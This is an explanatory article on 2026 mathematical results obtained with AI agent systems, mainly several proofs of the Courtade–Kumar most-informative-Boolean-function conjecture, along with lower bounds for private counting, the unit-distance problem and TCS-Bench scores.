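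Adding noise to the daily counts gives an error of √n, and adding it to the totals gives an error of n. When n is a power of two, the block method's error is at most (1 + log₂ n)^(3/2). For n = 2²⁰, about a million days, the error is 1,024 with noise on the daily counts, about a million with noise on the totals, and at most about 96 with the block method.

The question is whether any factorization has error that grows more slowly than the block method's. As of July 2026, *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026) gave the general lower bound as log n, while the error of every known construction grew like (log n)^(3/2). That paper closed the gap only for factorizations whose entries are all 0 or 1. A general factorization may use fractions and negative numbers, so its terms can cancel, and it may use any number of intermediate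 counts.

Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations*, show that none of this freedom helps much. For some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large n, every real factorization satisfies

cost ≥ c · (log n / log log n)^(3/2).

This result concerns growth rates and has little practical use for anyone who runs a website. If we ignore constants and use natural logarithms, the new expression permanently overtakes the old bound of log n only at around n = 10⁴⁰.

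The proof starts by looking at one intermediate count at a time. Each has a column in A and a row in B. Let N be the squared length of the column and L the sum of absolute values in the row. Hölder's inequality, a standard way to bound a sum of products, gives

sum of N^(1/3) · L^(2/3) over all intermediate counts ≤ n · cost^(2/3).

If the left side has to be large, so does the cost.

The proof shows that it has to be large by examining Q at one time scale after another. For each scale w, a power of two, the proof divides the n days into blocks of w days and uses a pattern that is positive on the first half of a block and negative on the second (a Haar wavelet). For w = 4, scaled to length 1, the pattern is ½, ½, −½, −½, and its running totals are ½, 1, ½, 0. For every w, the totals return to zero by the end of the block, so the blocks don't interfere with each other. Restricted to scale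 w, Q therefore stretches exactly n/w independent directions, each by a factor of √((w² + 2)/12).

Any factorization must reproduce that stretching at every scale. The proof sorts the rows of B by numerical sparsity, roughly the number of days over which a row spreads its weight. At each scale, the rows concentrated on few days can't supply all the stretching, so the other rows must supply some of it. A bound on what those rows can contribute shows how much of the sum on the left they must account for. Adding this up over all log₂ n scales gives a total of at least order n · log n / log log n. Dividing by n and raising to the power 3/2 gives the theorem.

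According to the paper, a "fully automated Gemini-based agentic system" obtained this proof, which the authors verified and lightly revised. Google's researchers shared the result with Bulanek and colleagues, who had studied the same cost for data streams. That group soon independently found a bound that is stronger by a factor of √(log log n), with a proof that also came from an AI system, developed at UCLA. In concurrent work, Bhowmik and Hasan removed the log log n factors altogether, which shows that the block method is optimal up to a constant factor.

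### Coresets, sparse regression, embeddings and quantization

Subspace approximation looks for the k-dimensional subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue) that minimizes the sum of the p-th powers of its distances to a large set of data points. A strong coreset is a small reweighted sample of the points that gives this sum for every such subspace with a relative error of at most ε. In a FOCS 2025 paper, Woodruff and Taisuke Yasuda gave a sampling rule for p > 2 that needs about k^(p/2)/ε^p points. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓₚ Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) reduces this to about k^(p/2)/ε². For p = 4 and an error of 1%, the factor that depends on ε falls from 100 million to 10,000. The sampling rule is the same, but the new proof accounts for the cap on the sampling probabilities throughout its estimate of how many points survive each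 round. The paper also improves the bound for p between 1 and 2, but Lin and colleagues credit Colosseum only with the case p > 2.

Sparse least squares is the problem of fitting data with only a few of the available variables, such as predicting patients' recovery times from ten measurements out of thousands. Finding the best ten is hard, so fast algorithms use more, up to about κ times as many. The restricted condition number, κ, is large when small groups of variables nearly duplicate one another. Kyriakos Axiotis and Maxim Sviridenko published an algorithm with this guarantee in JMLR in 2021 and conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm could improve on it. The new result shows that no such algorithm can guarantee κ^0.99 times as many, or κ to any other fixed power below 1, assuming a version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis. This hypothesis is an unproven statement that small,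 weakly connected clusters in a graph are hard to detect. Google's post describes the topic as sparse convex optimization, a broader class of problems that the result also covers because it includes least squares.

The embedding result concerns search systems that represent each document by a set of vectors and score it by how well its best vector matches the query. Search is faster with one vector per document, but that vector may need a huge number of coordinates to reproduce the scores. For sets of up to m vectors and an error of ε, the known upper bound on the number of coordinates was m to a power of order 1/ε², while the lower bound had an exponent of order only 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these bounds are m¹⁰⁰ and m¹⁰. The new lower bound raises the exponent to 1/ε^(2−2δ), where δ can be any fixed positive number, however small. It holds even if the vectors are chosen with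 full knowledge of the data.

Quantization means storing each coordinate of a vector in only a few bits, which saves memory in search systems and language models. A common method mixes the coordinates with a randomized Hadamard transform, a fast kind of rotation, then adds a random offset (a dither) to each coordinate before rounding so that the errors average out to zero. An earlier method needed another transform and another round of quantization for the leftover error to estimate inner products accurately, but the new method needs neither. With b bits per coordinate in d dimensions, its mean squared error in an inner product is at most about 8.2/(d · 4^b) times the squared length of the other vector, so each extra bit cuts the bound by a factor of four. The constant is about 5.9 times smaller than before.

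Among these four problems, Woodruff worked on both the earlier and the new bound for coresets, and Rajesh Jayaram worked on both for embeddings. Even if the agents then found the proofs without help, experts had picked precise questions on which they could recognize an improvement.

### The unit-distance problem

Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs, as two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős found grids in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that it can never grow as fast as n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ > 0. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. For some fixed δ > 0, it gives sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n. Noga Alon and eight other mathematicians simplified and verified the argument.

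Lin and colleagues then ran Colosseum on the problem without internet access, and the run took 15 rounds of exploration. In each round, agents propose strategies in parallel and critics attack them. Other agents then combine small random groups of strategies, together with the criticisms, until one strategy is left. Several groups can include the same proposal, which gives a good idea more than one chance to survive. A "readiness gate" then checks whether the remaining strategy is definite enough to split into sections of a proof. If not, the next round starts with a shared directory of lemmas, references and failed approaches, including exactly where each one failed.

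The agents produced a 22-page draft that used the same central construction from number theory as OpenAI's proof. They worked offline, so they couldn't look that proof up. But the people who started the run knew that the conjecture was false, and a prompt asking for a counterexample would have given the agents that hint, which mathematicians had mostly lacked.

Lin and colleagues write that the draft was "pursuing" an explicit bound, which is weaker than saying it proves one. If WATTBA's seven problems are the same as theirs, this draft must be among the six proofs that experts approved.

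### TCS-Bench and the two Gemini models

Lin and colleagues, who did the research, name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model for the open problems, and so does WATTBA. Google's post attributes the seven solutions to agent teams paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers' account deserves more weight than a short product announcement. The only offline run Lin and colleagues describe, on unit distances, also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, although some accounts say Flash later reproduced part of the results offline.

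Flash did contribute to the 71% score on TCS-Bench. The benchmark's 300 tasks come from conference papers published from 2020 to 2026, and each requires a complete proof of one theorem, with the necessary definitions provided. An automatic grader compares the answer with the published proof. On a separate set of 100 expert-labeled proofs, the grader was right more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in Colosseum |
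|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, choosing one of their two proofs | – | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68.0% | – |

The 71% score is for Colosseum's use of 3.1 Pro and Flash together, not for either model alone. Colosseum produced one proof with each model, and Flash then wrote eight independent critiques of the 3.1 Pro proof. Colosseum submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five critiques, and otherwise submitted Flash's proof.

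Combining the two runs works because they often solved different problems. The run with 3.1 Pro solved 162 and the run with Flash solved 165, but they had only 95 in common. Together they solved 232, and the selection rule picked a correct proof for 213 of those. Part of the gain may come from having two attempts, but the published results don't include two runs with the same model for comparison.

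Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rises from 30.3% to 54.0% with the harness, which is the best evidence here that the harness helps. But Colosseum also used far more computation (its search for a strategy alone started from 32 candidates), so better organization may not explain the whole rise.

The lead over GPT-5.6 Pro is weaker evidence. It is nine problems out of 300, a gap that chance or the grader's mistakes could produce, and GPT-5.6 Pro reached its score without Colosseum.

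## September 2026: the proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture

Let X be a string of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A noisy line transmits X, flipping each bit independently with probability p, where p is at most ½, and the received string is Y. Let f(X) be the one-bit answer to a yes-or-no question about X, such as whether the first bit is a 1 or whether most of the bits are 1s. Courtade and Kumar asked which answer gives the most information about Y, and conjectured that nothing does better than copying one bit of X. Mathematicians call a function that copies one bit a dictator, because that bit alone decides the result.

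Information has an exact meaning here. If an answer is "yes" with probability q, its entropy is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is. A fair coin has entropy 1, a certain answer has entropy 0, and h(0.1) is about 0.469. The mutual information I(f(X);Y) is the entropy of f(X) before anyone has seen Y, minus the entropy that remains on average afterwards. The conjecture is that

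I(f(X);Y) ≤ 1 − h(p)

for every n, every p and every function f.

A dictator function, such as the first bit of X, reaches this limit. That bit is a fair coin, so its entropy is 1 bit. It differs from the first bit of Y with probability p, and the other bits of Y don't help predict it. Its remaining entropy given Y is therefore h(p), and the information is 1 − h(p), or 0.531 bits for p = 0.1.

The majority of three bits is a natural rival. With p = 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

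1. Four of the eight possible strings have a majority of 1s, so the answer starts with entropy 1.
2. If Y is 111, each bit of X is a 1 with probability 0.9. The majority of X is then 1 with probability 0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 = 0.972, and the remaining entropy is h(0.972) = 0.184. The string 000 gives the same entropy.
3. If Y has two 1s and a 0, the majority of X is 1 when both received 1s are correct (probability 0.81), or when only one is correct and the received 0 was a 1 (0.18 · 0.1 = 0.018). These add up to 0.828, and the remaining entropy is h(0.828) = 0.662. Strings with two 0s and a 1 give the same entropy.
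4. Two of the eight received strings are unanimous and six are not, so the average remaining entropy is ¼ · 0.184 + ¾ · 0.662 = 0.543.
5. The information is 1 − 0.543 = 0.457 bits.

A unanimous Y reveals the majority with 97% certainty, compared with 90% for a dictator. But only a quarter of the received strings are unanimous, and the others lower the average.

### Thirteen years of partial results

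A Boolean function of n bits gives a one-bit answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. There are 256 for three bits, about 4.3 billion for five and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. Courtade and Kumar confirmed their conjecture by computer for small n, but no such search can cover every n.

A standard argument covers every n, but its upper bound of (1 − 2p)² is too weak. At p = 0.1 it allows 0.64 bits instead of 0.531. In 2016 Alex Samorodnitsky proved the full conjecture for high noise, meaning all p within some fixed distance of ½ that does not depend on n. Very little information is left in that range. At p = 0.45 a dictator has about 0.007 bits. In January 2026 two of the later Google authors extended the range, but this approach still could not handle lower noise.

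Other results proved restricted versions of the conjecture. *On the Courtade-Kumar conjecture for certain classes of Boolean functions* (2017) proves the inequality at every noise level for some functions that answer "yes" on the first k strings in dictionary order. In 2018 Georg Pichler, Pablo Piantanida and Gerald Matz proved a version in which the receiver must also reduce Y to one bit, which is easier to prove because the reduction discards information.

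Kesal (2015) had also announced a proof of the whole conjecture, in *Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*. Specialists evidently didn't accept it, since papers still described the problem as open for another decade. The other proofs of September 2026 include one by Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists the conjecture among the results of an unreleased OpenAI model.

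### Comparing rates of loss

Chen and colleagues compare how fast f and a dictator lose information as the noise increases, rather than comparing the two at one fixed noise level. This is the differential-equation method that the Hong Kong authors published in 2025.

Suppose each bit flips at random moments, on average once per unit of time. After time t, a bit differs from its original value with probability p = (1 − e^(−2t))/2, which starts at 0 and approaches ½. At t = 0 there is no noise, so a dictator has 1 bit of information and f(X) has at most 1 bit. It is then enough to prove this:

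*Whenever f(X) and a dictator have the same amount of information about Y, f(X) is losing it at least as fast.*

If that holds, the information for f(X) can never exceed that for the dictator, because it starts equal or lower and would drop below again as soon as the two became equal. The comparison is made at equal amounts of information, which f(X) and the dictator usually reach at different times.

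The rate of loss has an explicit formula. For each received string y, let g(y) be the probability that f(X) is "yes" given that Y = y. For the majority of three, these are the numbers 0.972, 0.828, 0.172 and 0.028 from above. Picture the strings as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. An edge whose ends have the values u and w gets the cost

j(u, w) = ½ (u − w) · [log₂(u/(1 − u)) − log₂(w/(1 − w))].

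An edge contributes zero if the values at its two ends are equal, and its contribution grows as they move apart. The rate of loss is the sum of n averages, one for each direction, where each average is taken over the contributions of the edges in that direction.

For a dictator at p = 0.1, every edge in the direction of the dictator's bit joins 0.9 to 0.1 and contributes 0.8 · log₂ 9 = 2.536. All other edges join equal values and contribute 0. The table gives the formula's values for four questions at p = 0.1.

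| Question about X | Information, in bits | Rate of loss | Rate for a dictator with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first bit a 1? | 0.531 | 2.536 | 2.536 |
| Are most of three bits 1s? | 0.457 | 2.539 | 2.110 |
| Are two bits both 1s? | 0.397 | 2.086 | 1.790 |
| Do two bits differ? | 0.320 | 2.800 | 1.400 |

At this noise level, the question whether two bits are both 1s loses information more slowly than the dictator, but it also has less left, 0.397 bits. A dictator with that little left would lose information more slowly still, at a rate of 1.790. The question whether two bits differ loses information exactly twice as fast as a dictator with the same amount left, because flipping either bit reverses the answer.

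### Removing the number of bits

The edge formula still involves a cube with 2ⁿ corners. Chen and colleagues remove n with a lower bound of the form

total edge cost ≥ B(m, e).

Here m is the average of g over the cube, which is the share of strings for which f outputs "yes". The number e is the average of h(g), which is the entropy that remains once Y is known. B is a fixed function of m and e.

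They prove the bound by induction on the dimension. Cut the cube in two along one direction. One half is a smaller cube with mean a and average entropy r, and the other has mean b and average entropy s. The total cost is the average of the two halves' costs plus the average cost of the edges that cross the cut. If the bound already holds for the halves, it holds for the whole cube as long as

ζ(a, b, r, s) + ½ B(a, r) + ½ B(b, s) ≥ B((a + b)/2, (r + s)/2),

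where ζ is the lowest average cost that crossing edges could have, given those two means and two entropies. The induction starts from a single point, which has no edges and where B is zero. Chen and colleagues call this condition a Bellman inequality, after Richard Bellman, whose method of dynamic programming also builds up the solution of a large problem from those of smaller ones.

n no longer appears, so one inequality about four numbers covers cubes of every size. But ζ allows any set of crossing edges, including sets that no noisy yes-or-no function could produce. The Bellman inequality is therefore stronger than the conjecture and might be false for a given B even if the conjecture is true, so the proof depends on choosing the right B.

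For balanced functions, B(½, e) has to be the dictator's own rate of loss, which is

η(e) = (1 − 2q) · log₂((1 − q)/q), where h(q) = e and q ≤ ½.

A balanced function can have unbalanced halves, though, so the induction needs a formula for other means as well. For balanced functions, Chen and colleagues use

φ(m, e) = η(e) − |1 − 2m| · log₂((1 − v)/v), where h(v)/(1 − 2v) = e/|1 − 2m|.

At m = ½ the subtracted term is zero.

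The majority of three shows how closely this formula fits. Its cube can be cut in half along the third bit. In the half where that bit of Y is 1, the four values of g are 0.972, 0.828, 0.828 and 0.172, which average 0.7. The values in the other half average 0.3, and the average entropy is 0.543 in both halves. The formula gives 2.110 for the whole cube and 1.379 for each half, so the crossing edges must contribute the difference of 0.731.

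The actual crossing edges contribute 0.846, which is more than enough, but the smallest contribution from any conceivable set is exactly the required 0.731. In the set that attains it, about 71% of the edges join 0.22 to 0.78, and the rest are divided equally between edges that join 0 to 0 and edges that join 1 to 1. The number v in the formula is the same 0.22, and the two sides are equal whenever the halves have mirror-image means and equal entropies. A proof therefore cannot use rough estimates near these cases.

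### Functions that are not balanced

The formula φ is too weak for unbalanced functions. For example, two bits are both 1s in only a quarter of the strings, so the function that checks for this starts with 0.811 bits of entropy instead of 1. At p = 0.1, φ guarantees a loss rate of 1.590, but a dictator function with the same information has a loss rate of 1.790, so the comparison fails.

What the comparison requires is simple to write down. The information is I = h(m) − e, and a dictator with that much information has remaining entropy 1 − I. The required rate is therefore

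ψ(m, e) = η(1 − h(m) + e).

The Hong Kong authors proposed taking B to be the larger of φ and ψ at each point. Since B is never below ψ, a proof of the Bellman inequality for B would settle the conjecture for all functions. Taking the maximum helps at the two halves, where a larger B increases the left side of the inequality, but it can also make the inequality harder to satisfy, because B appears on the right side too.

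For balanced functions, ψ and φ both equal the dictator's rate. But the halves of a balanced function can be unbalanced. For the halves of the majority function, ψ is 1.491 and φ is 1.379.

### From fourteen unknowns to three

Chen and colleagues describe the conjecture at this point as an optimization problem in 14 variables, which presumably come from ζ. When two means and two entropies are fixed, a general theorem about convex sets implies that the minimum can be reached with at most five kinds of crossing edge. Each kind has a value at each end, which gives ten variables. The five proportions in which the kinds occur add up to 1, so they give four more.

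Fourteen unknowns are too many to search by brute force. Even a grid with ten divisions per unknown, which would be much too coarse, would have 10¹⁴ boxes. Chen and colleagues therefore replace ζ with lower bounds that depend only on the two means and two entropies.

One way to get such a bound is to look for an expression

k + αu + βw + γ h(u) + δ h(w)

with fixed coefficients that never exceeds the cost j(u, w). Its average over any set of crossing edges depends only on the four given averages, so the same bound applies however the edges are arranged. If the expression equals the cost for three kinds of edge, and some mixture of those three has the right averages, then the mixture is the cheapest set and the bound is exact. The 0.22–0.78 example above arises in this way, with the corner edges 0–0 and 1–1 as the other two kinds. A different bound replaces the crossing edges by their averages,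 using the convexity of the cost. A third follows from the log-sum inequality, a standard tool of information theory, and measures how far the two entropies are below the largest values their means allow.

Chen and colleagues begin with the proof for φ. They separately handle the cases where both means are extremely close to 0 or 1, with distances from the nearer end that add up to less than 0.0001. For the other cases, they let G be their explicit lower bound for ζ minus the amount the inequality requires, and show that G is never negative. If G were negative somewhere, it would have a minimum below zero for some fixed pair of entropies. At a minimum in the interior of the allowed range, the slopes of G in both means would have to be zero, which they prove is impossible. The minimum would therefore have to lie on the boundary, where, for example, the two means are equal, one mean is ½, or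 all the values in one half of the cube are the same. They rule out each of these cases, some by computation.

The next step is to prove the inequality for the larger function B. Where φ is at least as large as ψ for the whole cube, the inequality for φ implies the one for B, because replacing φ with B can only increase the terms for the halves. Where ψ is larger, a convexity argument bounds the required amount by a quantity that depends on r and s only through their average. The remaining unknowns are the two means and the average entropy.

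### Proving an inequality box by box

Chen and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers, to prove inequalities over continuous ranges. Testing individual points wouldn't be enough, because an inequality could fail between them.

A much simpler example is proving that t(1 − t) is below 0.26 for all t between 0 and 1. When t is between 0.49 and 0.50, 1 − t is between 0.50 and 0.51, so the product is between 0.245 and 0.255. This proves the claim for every number in that interval. For the wider interval from 0.4 to 0.5, the same method gives an upper limit of 0.30, which is too high, so the program has to cut the interval into smaller pieces. The closer the two sides of the inequality are, the smaller the pieces need to be.

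The sharper claim that t(1 − t) ≤ ¼ is also true, with equality at t = ½. No interval around ½ can pass the test, however narrow, because the upper limits for t and 1 − t are both above ½, so their product is above ¼. Algebra proves the claim, since ¼ − t(1 − t) = (t − ½)². The Bellman inequality has many such points of equality, and also places where a mean or an entropy approaches 0 and the logarithms grow without limit. All of these need ordinary mathematical arguments, and only the remaining range is suitable for cutting into boxes.

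The table shows how Chen and colleagues divide the range for B. The problem's symmetries let them assume that a is the smaller mean and is at least as close to 0 as b is to 1.

| Positions of the means | Part of the range | Method |
|---|---|---|
| both at most ½ | a + b at most 1/16 | estimates, with smaller computations |
| both at most ½ | b at least 2³² times a | an estimate and one numerical comparison |
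| both at most ½ | the rest | boxes in three unknowns |
| on either side of ½ | both between 0.1 and 0.9 | estimates, with computations over the whole square |
| on either side of ½ | a mean extremely close to 0, both means very close to opposite ends, or an average entropy of at most 0.000001 | estimates, with smaller computations |
| on either side of ½ | the rest | boxes in three unknowns |

A short argument proves the second row, which covers every ratio b/a of at least 2³². The cost of the crossing edges is at least half the distance between the means, multiplied by log₂(b/a). In this range the logarithm is at least 32, so the cost is at least 16 · (b − a). This is enough, because the inequality requires less than 11.56 · (b − a).

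Logarithms also help make the remaining boxes manageable. When both means are at most ½, the unknowns are log₂(b/a) (from 0 to 32), b (from 1/32 to ½), and the average entropy as a fraction of its maximum (from 0 to 1). A program repeatedly bisects this box at exact fractions and stops subdividing a piece once one of eight sufficient conditions holds throughout it. One condition saves a good deal of work by using the fact that, for fixed means, the difference between the two sides is bounded below by a concave function of the average entropy. The graph of a concave function never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points, so if this function is nonnegative at both ends of an entropy interval, it is also nonnegative in between.

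Chen and colleagues call the result a certificate, a record of all the pieces and the calculation that settles each one. A checker separately confirms that the pieces cover the entire box and that each calculation is correct. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, may be used to choose where to cut, but never to decide whether an inequality holds. The arithmetic used for that decision always rounds outwards, so the true value can't fall outside the calculated range.

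One group of auxiliary estimates covered 45,425 intervals and required seven comparisons for each, or 317,975 in total. Chen and colleagues ran the comparisons twice on the same intervals, once with 384-bit numbers and once with 512-bit numbers. Another group of estimates needed 22,086 records. Their paper prints digital fingerprints of the data files within the proofs so that readers can confirm they have the same files.

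### Why the Lean version is so long

In the written paper, these calculations depend on interval arithmetic programs outside Lean, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies on those programs being correct. For the Lean version, they also had to turn the numerical certificates into proofs, which the kernel checked along with the rest.

That takes a lot of code because Lean does not treat a logarithm as a string of digits. It is an exact real number with a definition, and anyone who wants to use the fact that it is larger than some fraction has to prove it. One step in the paper needs the comparison

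(4/5) · ln(103/100) > ln(50/49).

A calculator confirms this at once, with 0.0236 on the left and 0.0202 on the right. An exact proof multiplies both sides by 5 and removes the logarithms, which leaves a statement about whole numbers:

103⁴ · 49⁵ > 100⁴ · 50⁵.

Lean can check that by multiplication. Most of the comparisons in the certificates are more complicated, since they contain entropies and inverse functions, with rounded bounds for each. If each of the 317,975 comparisons took ten lines, that group alone would fill more than three million lines. That group also involves only one unknown, and with three unknowns, halving the width of the boxes multiplies their number by eight.

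This helps explain the total of 50 million lines that WATTBA reports. According to Math Inc. (2026), a company that formalizes mathematics with AI, the largest formalization projects by human teams rarely exceed about 500,000 lines. The Courtade–Kumar code is a hundred times longer, but most of it probably repeats the same few kinds of argument with different numbers. Chen and colleagues list "generator development" among the tasks for which they used AI, so presumably much of the code was generated by programs written for the purpose, rather than line by line by a language model. The computations ran on Google's distributed computing infrastructure.

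A cleverer proof would very likely have been shorter, because the length comes from the method rather than the conjecture, which fits on one line. But the box method suits an agent team, whose members can work on different regions independently, as they can on separate lemmas. The reliability of a Lean check of such code depends on the code's statement and settings as well as its length.

### The Hong Kong researchers and the AI

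The collaboration began after one of the Hong Kong team's conjectures turned out to be false. In their 2025 paper, Chen, Amin Gohari and Chandra Nair had stated a main conjecture, which would settle the balanced case, and a more general one in an appendix. Google's researchers, who were already trying to prove the Courtade–Kumar conjecture with AI, ran Gemini in Stellar Colosseum. It found counterexamples to the more general conjecture near the edge of the range of the four parameters.

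The counterexamples did not disprove the main conjecture, but they showed that the method needed stronger lower bounds. Google's researchers sent the counterexamples to the Hong Kong team, who developed new bounds that made the approach look feasible again. The two groups then began to collaborate formally.

The Hong Kong researchers supplied the overall strategy, including the choice of B as the larger of φ and ψ. They also gave the AI feedback throughout and provided one of the main lower bounds. The AI took the lead in dividing the range into regions, and it developed new theoretical arguments and the interval calculations for those regions. Chen and colleagues found it especially good at searching through possible inequalities, identifying difficult cases near the boundary and improving bounds that people had suggested.

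Their statement that the AI handled the step from balanced to unbalanced functions without human input needs qualifying. The Hong Kong team had supplied the function B for the unbalanced case, so the AI did not have to find the inequality. The AI proved that inequality in the part of the paper that contains most of the regions in the table above.

WATTBA, relaying Google, says the Hong Kong researchers reduced the conjecture to a problem with fourteen unknowns, and Gemini models then did most of the calculations and checks. This seems to give AI less credit than the paper does, which attributes the "overwhelming majority" of new ideas and results to AI. The paper is the better source, because the people who did the work wrote it. The three Hong Kong authors also agreed to that statement, although they had every reason to want credit for their own share.

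Contributing most of the ideas doesn't necessarily mean making the most important contribution. The reduction may count as only a few ideas, but without it there would have been no finite problem to divide into regions. But the reduction alone had not been enough to prove even the balanced case. The proof still needed a long series of estimates, many of them delicate, and the AI supplied most of them.

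## September to November 2026: other proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture

Chen and colleagues were still writing up their proof when they heard that Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran had a very different one. The two teams agreed to post at the same time, and Vu and Tran (2026) thank Chen's team for this in *Dictators are most informative*. (Other papers cite Vu and Tran as Ky and Tran.) Dimiter Kramer and Mert Saglam posted *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* in November, but they date their work to September too.

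| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| by 17 September | Kramer and Saglam have a proof that uses Fourier analysis |
| by 20 September | they finish writing a simpler proof by induction |
| 21–22 September | Vu and Tran, Chen and colleagues, and Mahdavifar and Beirami first submit their papers |
| 24 September | date on two further proofs from OpenAI |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases both |
| November | Kramer and Saglam post the induction proof as a paper |

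The three papers submitted on 21 and 22 September were first by submission date. Kramer and Saglam have the earliest dated proof, but its date comes from the change history of their public code repository, which takes its dates from the author's own computer. Chen and colleagues don't say when they finished. Soon after they posted, Matthew Ho and a collaborator sent them an outline of another induction argument, with a folder of Lean files but no written proof.

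The groups appear to have found their proofs separately, but they had sources in common. Vu had been a postdoc in Hong Kong under Chandra Nair, one of Chen's coauthors. Nair introduced him to the problem and shared ideas about it. Mahdavifar and Beirami use two formulas from the Hong Kong team's 2025 paper. Both pairs also build on work by Lei Yu, who had proved the conjecture for balanced functions whenever the flip probability p is at least 0.043.

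### A lead that would have to grow

Chen and colleagues compare f(X) with a dictator when both have the same amount of information about Y. Vu and Tran, like Mahdavifar and Beirami, compare them at the same noise level. Both pairs show that if f(X) had more information than the dictator at some low noise level, the difference would have to grow as the noise decreased further. But f(X) can't have more information than the dictator when there is no noise, so it can't have more at low noise either.

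This argument is easier for increasing functions, whose answer never changes from "yes" to "no" when a 0 in the input becomes a 1. Courtade and Kumar had shown that sorting turns any function into an increasing one. Sorting compares each pair of strings that differ only in the first bit and, if just one of them gets a "yes", moves it to the string whose first bit is 1. It then does the same for the other bits. This keeps the number of "yes" answers and never reduces the information.

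For example, the function that checks whether two bits differ outputs "yes" for 01 and 10. Sorting along the first bit leaves 10 alone and moves the "yes" from 01 to 11. The new function outputs "yes" for 10 and 11, so it is a dictator. At p = 0.1, the information rises from 0.320 to 0.531 bits.

The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the answer. If one bit has a large enough influence, a direct estimate settles the matter. Write ρ = 1 − 2p and let a be the influence of some bit of an increasing function. The function can't beat a dictator if

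(1 − ρ²) · h((1 − ρa)/2) ≥ (1 − ρ²a) · h(p).

At p = 0.1, this holds whenever a is at least about 0.514. The majority of three bits falls just short of this threshold because each of its bits has influence ½.

Functions whose dependence is spread over several bits need a different argument. Fourier analysis expresses such a function as a sum of parity terms, each depending on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Noise multiplies a term that involves k bits by ρ^k, so at high noise only the terms with few bits matter. At low noise all the terms matter, and functions very different from a dictator can have almost as much information. At p = 0.001 a dictator has 0.989 bits of information and the parity of two bits has 0.979, although that parity agrees with either bit only half the time.

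Vu and Tran therefore divide the noise levels into six ranges. For p above 0.2, they combine the influence test with log-Sobolev contraction, by which noise leaves at most a fraction ρ² of the information. Between 0.01 and 0.2, they use Fourier bounds and add up the rate at which noise creates uncertainty. Below 0.01, they use the argument about the growing lead and need a lower bound on that rate. They separate a few influential bits from the variation in all the others with martingale entropy methods, which reveal the input bits one at a time and measure how much each adds. They also use Harris association, the fact that two increasing functions of independent bits are never negatively correlated.

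Mahdavifar and Beirami need only three ranges, with boundaries at about p = 0.043 and p = 0.0009. In the middle range they study each bit's pivotal set, which contains the settings of the other bits for which flipping that bit changes the answer. For the majority of three bits, the first bit is pivotal when the other two differ. If no bit has much influence, these sets are small, and by a logarithmic Sobolev inequality a small set must have a large boundary relative to its size. Much of the function's variation must then lie in terms with many bits, which respond most strongly to a change in the noise, so the lead would have to grow faster than the dictator allows.

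Both proofs use the fact that f answers only "yes" or "no", which Chen and colleagues' problem with fourteen unknowns leaves out.

### Induction without following the noise

Kramer and Saglam fix the noise level and use induction on the number of bits. Their idea is to prove a stronger bound, which depends on the share m of inputs that get a "yes":

Q = (1 − 2p)² · h(m) − [(1 − 2p)² − (1 − h(p))] · 4m(1 − m).

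They show that f(X) gives at most Q bits of information about Y, and that Q is at most the dictator's 1 − h(p). The two bounds are equal for balanced functions. For the function that checks whether two bits are both 1s, m is ¼. At p = 0.1, this function gives 0.397 bits, Q is 0.437, and the dictator gives 0.531.

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction, because the assumption about the smaller cases is stronger too, but the statement still has to be true. Courtade and Kumar had also suggested the bound (1 − h(p)) · h(m), which would be 0.431 in this example, but others later found functions that exceed it. The bound given by Q is slightly higher.

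For the induction step, Kramer and Saglam cut the cube of inputs in half along one bit, as Chen and colleagues do, but they choose a bit for which the share of "yes" answers differs by at most ½ between the two halves. Such a bit exists because the differences for any two bits add up to at most 1. The same is true of the probabilities in Chen and colleagues' induction, so they could probably have skipped the cases in which one half is almost always "yes" and the other almost always "no", apart from cubes with a single edge.

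Kramer and Saglam then derive two lower bounds on the margin between Q and the information. One is good when the answer depends strongly on the other bits, and the other when it depends on them weakly. A weighted sum of the two works in every case. They still have to prove an inequality about three bits in a chain, whose only unknowns are the correlation between the first and second bits and the correlation between the second and third. They expand it as a power series and prove that every coefficient is positive. The numerical part is a few comparisons between fractions, which a patient reader could check by hand.

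### Questions beyond the conjecture

Vu and Tran also asked what a function must look like if it comes close to the dictator's information. Vu and Tran (2026), in *Stability of the Courtade-Kumar inequality*, prove that if f(X) falls short by at most ε, then f agrees with some bit, or with its negation, on all but a fraction

10⁸ · ε / (ρ²(1 − ρ) · h(p))

of the inputs. With ε = 0, this shows that only dictators and their negations reach the maximum when p is strictly between 0 and ½. It also proves the conjecture again, since the proof doesn't assume it. As a numerical estimate it is very weak. At p = 0.1, guaranteeing 99% agreement takes a shortfall below about 6 × 10⁻¹² bits. The majority of three falls short by 0.074 bits and still agrees with its first bit on 75% of inputs.

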